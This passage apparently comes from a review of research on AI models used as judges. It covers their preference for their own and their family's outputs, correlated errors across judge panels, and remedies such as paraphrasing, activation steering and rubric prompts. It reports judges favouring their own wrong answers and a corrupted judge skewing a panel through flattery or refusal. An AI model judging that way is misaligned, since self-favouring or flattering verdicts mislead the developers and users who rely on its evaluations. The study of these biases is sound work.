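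The study's analysis of committees doesn't support the main text's claim that a committee's success depends first on accurate judges and second on a variety of families. The analysis covers all 2,497 committees of two to six members that the 12 judges could form, but it predicts the members' average self ratio when they judge alone, so it can't measure what voting adds. It also found higher self-preference among more accurate members. On code, an average accuracy 10 percentage points higher was associated with an average ratio about 1.8 higher, probably because GPT-5 was both the most accurate judge and by far the most biased. Having more families was associated with slightly higher self-preference on formatting rules and made no clear difference on code.

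A single corrupted judge can also skew a mixed panel. *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky) proves that the standard way of pooling votes puts no limit on the bias one such judge can introduce, for example by flattering or by refusing to answer on safety grounds. The paper proposes a more robust way to combine the scores, which protects against a judge that differs from the rest but not against a mistake that all the judges make.

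### Nine judges with two votes

The main weakness of mixed panels is that their judges can make the same mistakes. Pombal and colleagues looked at requirements that every candidate had failed, so the right verdict was always "not met". Their five judges still agreed with one another more than chance would predict, which means they tended to mark the same failed requirements as met.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much judges' errors overlap. Nine judges from seven families each labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences from MNLI, a dataset that asks whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli counted the most common label among 100 people as correct. Across all pairs of judges, the average correlation between errors was 0.391, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones.

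A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an effective number of raters. If k judges have errors of equal variance σ² and average correlation φ, the variance of their mean error is

σ² × (1 + (k − 1) × φ) / k.

For n independent judges, it would be σ² / n. Setting the two equal gives

n = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

The nine judges therefore provided about as much information as two independent ones. Adding more judges of the same sort would hardly help, because the equivalent number of independent judges, n, can never exceed 1/φ, or 2.56, and the first five judges already brought it to 1.96.

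Kohli repeated the test on three other tasks: SNLI, which is similar to MNLI; AlphaNLI, where raters choose which of two explanations fits a story; and RewardBench, where they choose the better of two answers. The table also gives the accuracy a panel would have if its members kept their individual error rates but made their errors independently.

| Task | Effective raters | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Panel if independent |
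|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The best single judge matched or beat the panel on every task. On MNLI, even when all nine judges gave the same label, they were wrong 9% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. Weighting the more accurate judges more heavily barely helped, and asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

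Choosing judges from different families didn't solve the problem either. The panel's two same-family pairs had correlations of about 0.44, only slightly above the 0.39 average for pairs from different families. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the effective number was 1.93, compared with 2.09 for an average panel of seven.

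Comparing the panel with the best single judge is somewhat unfair to the panel. Kohli needed the answer key to identify the best judge, which was Qwen3-32B on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI. Someone without an answer key might pick a worse judge, and a panel protects against that.

Nine independent votes is also too high a benchmark, because some items are hard for everyone, which makes errors correlate even if the judges never influence one another. Kohli drew ten human labels at random for each item, and these were worth only 5.8 independent votes on MNLI and 4.0 on AlphaNLI. Since the draws were independent, the whole loss came from differences between items. The models still did far worse. Even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, their votes were worth only 2.67 independent ones, so ambiguous questions can't be the full explanation.

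Three of the four tasks involved classification, and the fourth involved choosing between two answers. Kohli notes that judges' errors may overlap less or more when they assess long answers or review code. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) extended the test to 32 judges, but on the same three sentence tasks. By Kohli's measure, that panel was worth between 1.97 and 2.23 votes, no more than his panel of nine.

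### Favour cancels, shared error stays

These results don't undermine the case for balancing families, because the judges in the sentence tasks had no models from their own families to favour. A panel with two effective votes can still cancel family preference, since cancellation depends on the judges' preferences being opposed, not on their errors being independent. If A's judge adds 5 points for A and B's judge adds 5 for B, the two biases cancel when A is compared with B, even if the judges otherwise make all the same mistakes.

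It helps to write a rating as a sum:

rating = quality + favour for relatives + error shared by all judges + the judge's own error.

When a registry averages scores from one judge in each of k model families, the effect of errors specific to individual judges shrinks as k grows. The favour a judge shows its own family shrinks to 1/k of its size. If all the families are equally partial and each has a judge on the panel, every candidate receives the same favour. Averaging does not reduce the error that all the judges share.

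Suppose every judge gives 3 extra points to answers that sound confident, and A's agents sound more confident than B's. A then leads by 3 points on any panel. Excluding judges from the agents' own model families doesn't help, because unrelated judges make the same error. The same-family lift doesn't detect the error, because it compares judges with one another. UDA would train each judge to keep the error. In Żatuchin's reanalysis, all five models favored GPT-4's product descriptions and people didn't, which may be an error of this kind.

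Only an outside standard, such as human ratings or checkable answers, can expose such an error. It can also help in choosing the panel. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and tested whether replacing one or two of them improved the panel. On every dataset, they found a panel that was both more accurate, by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, and more diverse in its errors. The judges they removed ranked among the six most accurate, and the replacements ranked 15th or lower. The strong judges had been making nearly the same mistakes, which their brand names wouldn't have revealed. The search requires items with known answers, which can also be used to check the raters directly.

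## Paraphrasing the outputs or adjusting the judge

Changing the panel tries to balance out the judges' favouritism but leaves each judge as partial as before. The alternative is to make each judge less partial by disguising the text it reads or changing how it reaches a verdict. Disguise is meant to stop a judge from favouring its own text by keeping it from recognising that text. This requires changing the text itself, because judges favour their own answers even when the answers are unlabelled.

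### Replacing two words

Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested this on QuALITY, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions about passages of around 4,200 words. Five models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3) each answered 2,086 questions and gave a short reason for each answer. The same models then judged pairs of these answers. The researchers kept only pairs in which exactly one answer was correct, and only verdicts that stayed the same when the answers swapped places.

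The stronger models picked their own answers more often than those answers were better. DeepSeek-V3, for example, picked its own answer in 73% of its comparisons, though that answer was better in only 66%. The weaker models picked their own answers too rarely.

In a separate prompt, the researchers asked each judge which of the two answers it had written. Recognition correlated with self-preference at 0.63 in the harmful cases, where the judge's own answer was wrong and the rival's was right.

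To test whether recognition causes the preference, the researchers altered the answers. Llama 3.3 70B, which wasn't one of the judges, replaced two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms. For example, "the captain quickly hid the letter" might become "the captain swiftly concealed the letter". Recognition fell, and the judges picked the rival's correct answer more often. Four additional judges showed the same pattern (all figures in per cent):

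| Judge | Picked the rival's correct answer: before | After | Identified its own answer: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8 | 33.5 | 8.3 | 7.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8 | 32.2 | 67.0 | 65.9 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3 | 31.4 | 76.2 | 72.9 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6 | 63.9 | 46.2 | 42.8 |

The improvements are real but small. Kimi K2 still chose its own wrong answer about two-thirds of the time. Mistral Small improved most, although it had rarely identified its own answers before the swap. That is hard to explain if the swap works only by preventing models from recognizing their own answers.

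Familiarity, rather than recognition, could explain the result. Mahbub and Feng took the idea of small word changes from programs that detect machine-written text. These programs work because changing a few words in a model's own text makes it much less probable to that model, while the same change to other text has less effect. Swapping in synonyms therefore makes an answer less familiar to the judge as well as harder to recognise, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

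The swap might also have worked by making the answers worse. To check, the researchers had each judge rate altered answers by other models. Its verdicts changed much less than when the altered answer was its own. The researchers also hired 30 people to compare 500 answers with their altered versions, with five people judging each pair, and found no difference in quality. With 2,500 judgments, a preference of more than a few percentage points would probably have shown up.

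But the swap also makes judges less likely to choose their own correct answers. Let w be the share of comparisons in which the judge's answer is the right one. If the swap lowers the judge's rate of voting for itself by x when it is right and by y when it is wrong, its accuracy changes by

(1 − w) × y − w × x.

For DeepSeek-V3, with w = 0.66, y has to be almost twice x to break even. Its overall accuracy fell by 2.8%, and Llama 4 Maverick's fell by 1.1%. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the weakest judges, gained the most, at 5.4%. Accuracy rose for six of the nine judges, but a developer would usually want the strongest ones, and some of those lost accuracy.

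### Restyled programs

Mahbub and Feng also tried disguising code. They took short Python programs by Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B that had failed where a rival model's program worked. They had another model, Qwen3-Coder, rewrite the code in a different style without changing the comments, and discarded the 2% of rewrites whose output changed. Averaged over six rivals, Llama 3.1 70B chose the working program 30% of the time after the rewriting, up from 25%, and Llama 3.3 70B chose it 48% of the time, up from 32%.

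The researchers attribute the gain to reduced recognition, but the detailed results don't fit that explanation well. Against GPT-3.5, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy rose from 23% to 55% while its recognition barely changed, from 13.6% to 14.3%. Some of the groups are tiny, probably fewer than ten programs each. Rewriting a faulty program might make the fault easier to see, in which case any judge would do better. Showing the rewritten programs to unrelated judges would test this.

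### Paraphrasing into the judge's own style

Harmful self-preference and recognition both increased when Mahbub and Feng had each judge paraphrase the rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own words. This is surprising if small changes in style help, because removing the difference in style altogether should help more.

They attribute this to the judge picking the answer that matches its own once style is equal. In these cases the judge had already chosen the wrong option, so it repeats its mistake. They conclude that disguising text cannot remove self-preference completely, because the judge would have to disregard its own judgment of what is correct.

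The rise in recognition supports this explanation. When the judge has worded both answers, style gives no clue to which one it originally wrote, so a judge that relied on style should have become worse at identifying its own. Instead, the judge claimed its original answer as its own more often, presumably because it agreed with that answer. The 0.63 correlation is therefore weaker evidence that recognition causes self-preference, since agreement could produce both.

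A simpler possibility is that the paraphrase damaged the rival's answer. The judge was rewriting an argument for an option it had rejected, and may have misunderstood it or made it less convincing. The human quality check covered only the synonym swaps, so it doesn't rule this out.

The researchers then swapped the reasons to test whether judges favoured their own style or their own opinion. The judge wrote a reason for the rival's correct option, and the rival wrote one for the judge's wrong option. The three stronger judges moved towards the correct option, now supported by their own reasoning, while the two weaker judges moved further towards their own wrong option, now supported by the rival's. Mahbub and Feng infer that strong judges recognise and favour their own writing even when it contradicts their original choice.

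The same pattern would appear if every judge preferred the better argument. A strong model probably writes a better case for the correct option than its rival writes for the wrong one. When the judge is a weak model, the wrong option probably gets the better case. Again, having unrelated judges rate the same swapped answers could settle whether this explains the pattern.

### How much bias was there to remove?

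Roytburg and colleagues repeated the QuALITY experiment with three of the five judges and added their control, which replaces the judge's wrong answer with another model's (votes in per cent, excess in percentage points):

| Judge | Cases | Vote for own wrong answer | Vote for others' wrong answers | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2,259 | 30.0 | 36.5 | −6.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,341 | 33.5 | 41.1 | −7.6 |
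| Llama 4 Scout | 2,146 | 35.3 | 28.8 | +6.5 |

Two of the three judges favoured their own wrong answers less than other models' wrong answers, so they had no self-preference to remove. The third, Scout, favoured its own by 5.8 to 8.0 points when compared with each of four other models.

This changes how the synonym results should be interpreted. Llama 3.1 8B gained the most overall accuracy from the swap even though it wasn't biased towards itself. In the harmful cases, the right vote is always against the judge's own answer, so making a judge less likely to vote for its own answers improves its score there whether or not it favored them too much before. An improvement on those cases therefore doesn't prove that bias has fallen.

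The reanalysis doesn't overturn the whole study. Mahbub and Feng had found harmful self-preference only in the three larger models, and the judges' stronger reaction to changes in their own text remains unexplained. But Roytburg and colleagues didn't retest DeepSeek-V3 or Maverick as judges, so we still don't know how much of those models' apparent bias is ordinary error. The next step is to measure the excess bias before and after the synonym swap.

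### A neutral paraphraser and the family problem

Having every judge reword every rival's answer would be impractical with many judges, and the results above suggest it would backfire. It would be more practical to have one outside model paraphrase all the answers before any judge rates them.

The closest test comes from *Beyond the Surface*, in which Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in each pair in an "attractive" or a humorous style. The attractive style reduced the neutral-judge score of a Llama 3.1 8B version without instruction training from 18.7 points to 7.2. The 70B version's score fell from 3.3 to 1.4.

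The score may have dropped without any reduction in bias, because a guessing judge's score also falls when its own answers get better. Suppose DeepSeek-V3 improved the weaker model's answers so that they deserved to win 43% of comparisons instead of 31%. A guessing judge's score would then fall from 19 to 7 points without any change in the judge. The researchers report that the rewriting barely changed the meaning, but it could still have made clumsy answers more fluent.

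Paraphrasing in general risks hiding real differences in quality. Clear explanation is part of what makes an answer good, and a capable paraphraser may add clarity that the original lacked, or even correct a factual mistake. If rewriting raises a weak agent's score from 60 to 75 and a strong agent's from 85 to 88, the gap between them shrinks from 25 points to 13. For creative writing, paraphrasing may replace most of what the judge was meant to assess.

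No published study seems to have tested whether paraphrasing by an outside model reduces a judge's preference for its own family. The experiments described above all concern judges' preference for their own answers. The effect of paraphrasing in a pool would depend on what causes family preference.

In the earlier pool, every agent deserves 80, family A supplies 80% of the raters, and each rater adds 5 points for its own family, so A's agents score 84 and B's score 81. If the bias depends only on wording and an A model paraphrases every output, A's raters add 5 points to every agent, and all of them score 84. If a B model does the paraphrasing, all score 81. Only a paraphraser from a family that supplies none of the raters would return the scores to 80. The ranking is correct in all three cases, but how inflated the scores are depends on the paraphraser's family.

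Wording is unlikely to be the only cause. In *Who Judges Matters*, adding likelihood to the statistical model reduced the family effect by 61%. Even if that 61% were all due to wording, removing it would only shrink A's lead from 3 points to about 1.2. Paraphrasing also doesn't correct mistakes that the judge and candidate share. If a Qwen judge and a Qwen candidate have both learned the same false date, a faithful paraphrase of the candidate's answer will still contain it.

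Paraphrasing could make things worse if agents did it themselves. In the example, a B agent that had an A model reword its work would raise its score from 81 to 84. So the registry would have to paraphrase everyone's work itself.

An experiment on family preference could reuse the clinical answers collected by Ansari and colleagues. A model from a developer outside the study would paraphrase all the answers, the judges would rank them again, and the researchers would compare how much the judges favoured other models from their own families before and after paraphrasing. They would also need to check that the judges could still tell good answers from bad ones, because favouritism would also seem to disappear if paraphrasing made the answers too similar to rank reliably. Repeating the experiment with a paraphraser from another family would show whether the paraphraser's family affects the results.

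### Steering a judge from the inside

The other approach changes the judge and leaves the text alone. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) did this with activation steering. As a language model reads, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, that the next layer works from. The researchers averaged the judge's activations separately for biased and unbiased verdicts, then subtracted one average from the other. They can add the result, called a steering vector, to the activations whenever the model judges. In a second method, they adjusted a vector directly until the judge changed its verdicts on a set of examples.

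Llama 3.1 8B judged its own one-sentence news summaries against GPT-3.5's. Three models from other families also voted on which summary was better, and their votes divided the judge's choices into unjustified choices of its own summary, justified choices of its own summary, and correct choices of GPT-3.5's. An ideal intervention would change all the unjustified choices and none of the others. The table gives the percentage of the judge's choices that changed. "Names shown" means the prompt told the judge which summary was its own.

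| Intervention | Unjustified votes for itself | Justified votes for itself | Correct votes for the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged vector, names hidden | 97 | 87 | 23 |
| Averaged vector, names shown | 97 | 93 | 20 |
| Searched vector, names hidden | 97 | 47 | 50 |
| Searched vector, names shown | 23 | 78 | 83 |
| Further training on the neutral votes | 49 | 11 | 8 |

The abstract emphasises the 97%, but a judge that always voted against itself would score 100% in the first two columns and 0% in the third. The averaged vectors come close to those scores, so they seem to have turned the judge's preference for its own summaries into a preference for the rival's.

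Suppose that of a judge's 100 verdicts, 20 are unjustified votes for its own output, 40 are justified votes for its own output, and 40 are correct votes for the rival's, so the judge is right 80% of the time. The best of the four steering methods would lower that to 61%, while further training would raise it to 82%. The gain from training may be overstated, because the researchers appear to have trained on the same kinds of examples they tested. A simpler remedy, a warning in the prompt that evaluators tend to prefer their own outputs, changed none of the unjustified votes.

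The label "unjustified" is also doubtful. Human reviewers agreed with 85% to 91% of the neutral models' choices in the other two groups, but with only 44% in this one. Many of the votes that steering "corrected" may therefore have been reasonable.

Steering also requires access to the model's internals, so outside users of closed models such as GPT or Claude can't use it. Barzdukas and colleagues didn't test whether a vector built from a judge's own summaries affects how it treats summaries from other models in its family.

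Chen and colleagues found that training two different models on the same data also reduced self-preference in both. The method works by making the models more alike, which is a drawback for a rater pool because the pool needs raters that differ.

### Asking the judge different questions

Changing the instructions is easier, since it works with any model. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, began by measuring self-preference in 20 models. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave each model's answers to 100 tasks a score out of 10, and the researchers treated two answers as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 of each other. They then counted how often a judge picked its own answer over an equally good one both when it was shown first and when it was shown second, and subtracted how often the judge picked another model's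 answer over an equally good one from a third model.

Meituan's LongCat-Flash picked its own answer 74.1% of the time, against a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of 0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own answer 19.3% of the time, against a baseline of 42.2%, a bias of −0.229. Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them and three were close to neutral. A model's skill at writing answers didn't predict its bias.

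The researchers argue that the baseline removes general style preferences, but it does so only on average. Suppose a judge always picks the longer of two equally good answers, and its own are always the longest. It would pick its own every time and any other given answer half the time, which gives a bias of 0.5 even though authorship plays no part. Checking how the other judges vote on the same pairs would help detect this. Claude Sonnet 4.5's negative result should be read with the same caution, especially as Yang and colleagues measured it on only 100 tasks and other studies have found Claude models favouring themselves.

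Their remedy is to break the verdict into parts. The judge picks the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the answer that wins at least three of these wins overall. The hope is that a familiar style will sway the judge less on a question like "which is more accurate?" than on an overall impression.

This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average in four of the models that favoured themselves. LongCat's bias fell by 69.9%, so the average reduction for the other three was only about 10% to 19%, depending on how the researchers calculated the overall figure. The judges remained about as good at spotting clearly better answers. Asking them to explain their reasoning first sometimes increased the bias slightly, much as Roytburg and colleagues found with step-by-step reasoning. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate a judge's favour for its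 own answers from its favour for its family's.

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) made the widest comparison of remedies, testing nine ways of prompting or combining judges, including a plain baseline prompt, on five models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The most successful method combined a rubric with step-by-step reasoning and judged each pair of answers in both orders. On 400 MT-bench comparisons, it raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human verdicts from 58.0% to 69.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 63.5% to 71.0%. It made almost no difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-4o.

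On a harder test, where one answer is clearly better but the other looks more appealing, the same method lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 66.5% to 53.5%. The method declares a tie whenever the two answer orders produce different verdicts, and a tie is always wrong on that test. Step-by-step reasoning alone raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy there from 74% to 87%. The right remedy therefore depends on the judge and the task.

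The strongest bias in the study was toward formatting rather than authorship. Soumik showed judges the same content twice, once as plain prose and once with headings, bullet points and bold type. The share of votes for the formatted version minus the share for the plain one was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.10 for GPT-4o. Two people, one of them Soumik, preferred the formatted version only 57% of the time on a sample of 30 pairs, while four of the five model judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

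A pool of judges from different families can't cancel out the preference for formatting, because judges from most families share it. As Soumik suggests, a simple program can strip the formatting from every answer before judging. This avoids having to choose a paraphraser, leaves the wording unchanged, and would also remove a habit that models of one family may share. But in mathematics and code, where the judges' preference for formatting was generally strongest, the layout may help the reader.

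None of this shows which remedy works best against self-preference. Soumik ranks the nine methods by agreement with people, but a judge can agree with people more often and still favour its own family in its remaining mistakes. The paper doesn't report self-preference for each method, but someone could calculate it from the released data, which include every judge's verdicts on 100 pairs of answers by models from different developers.
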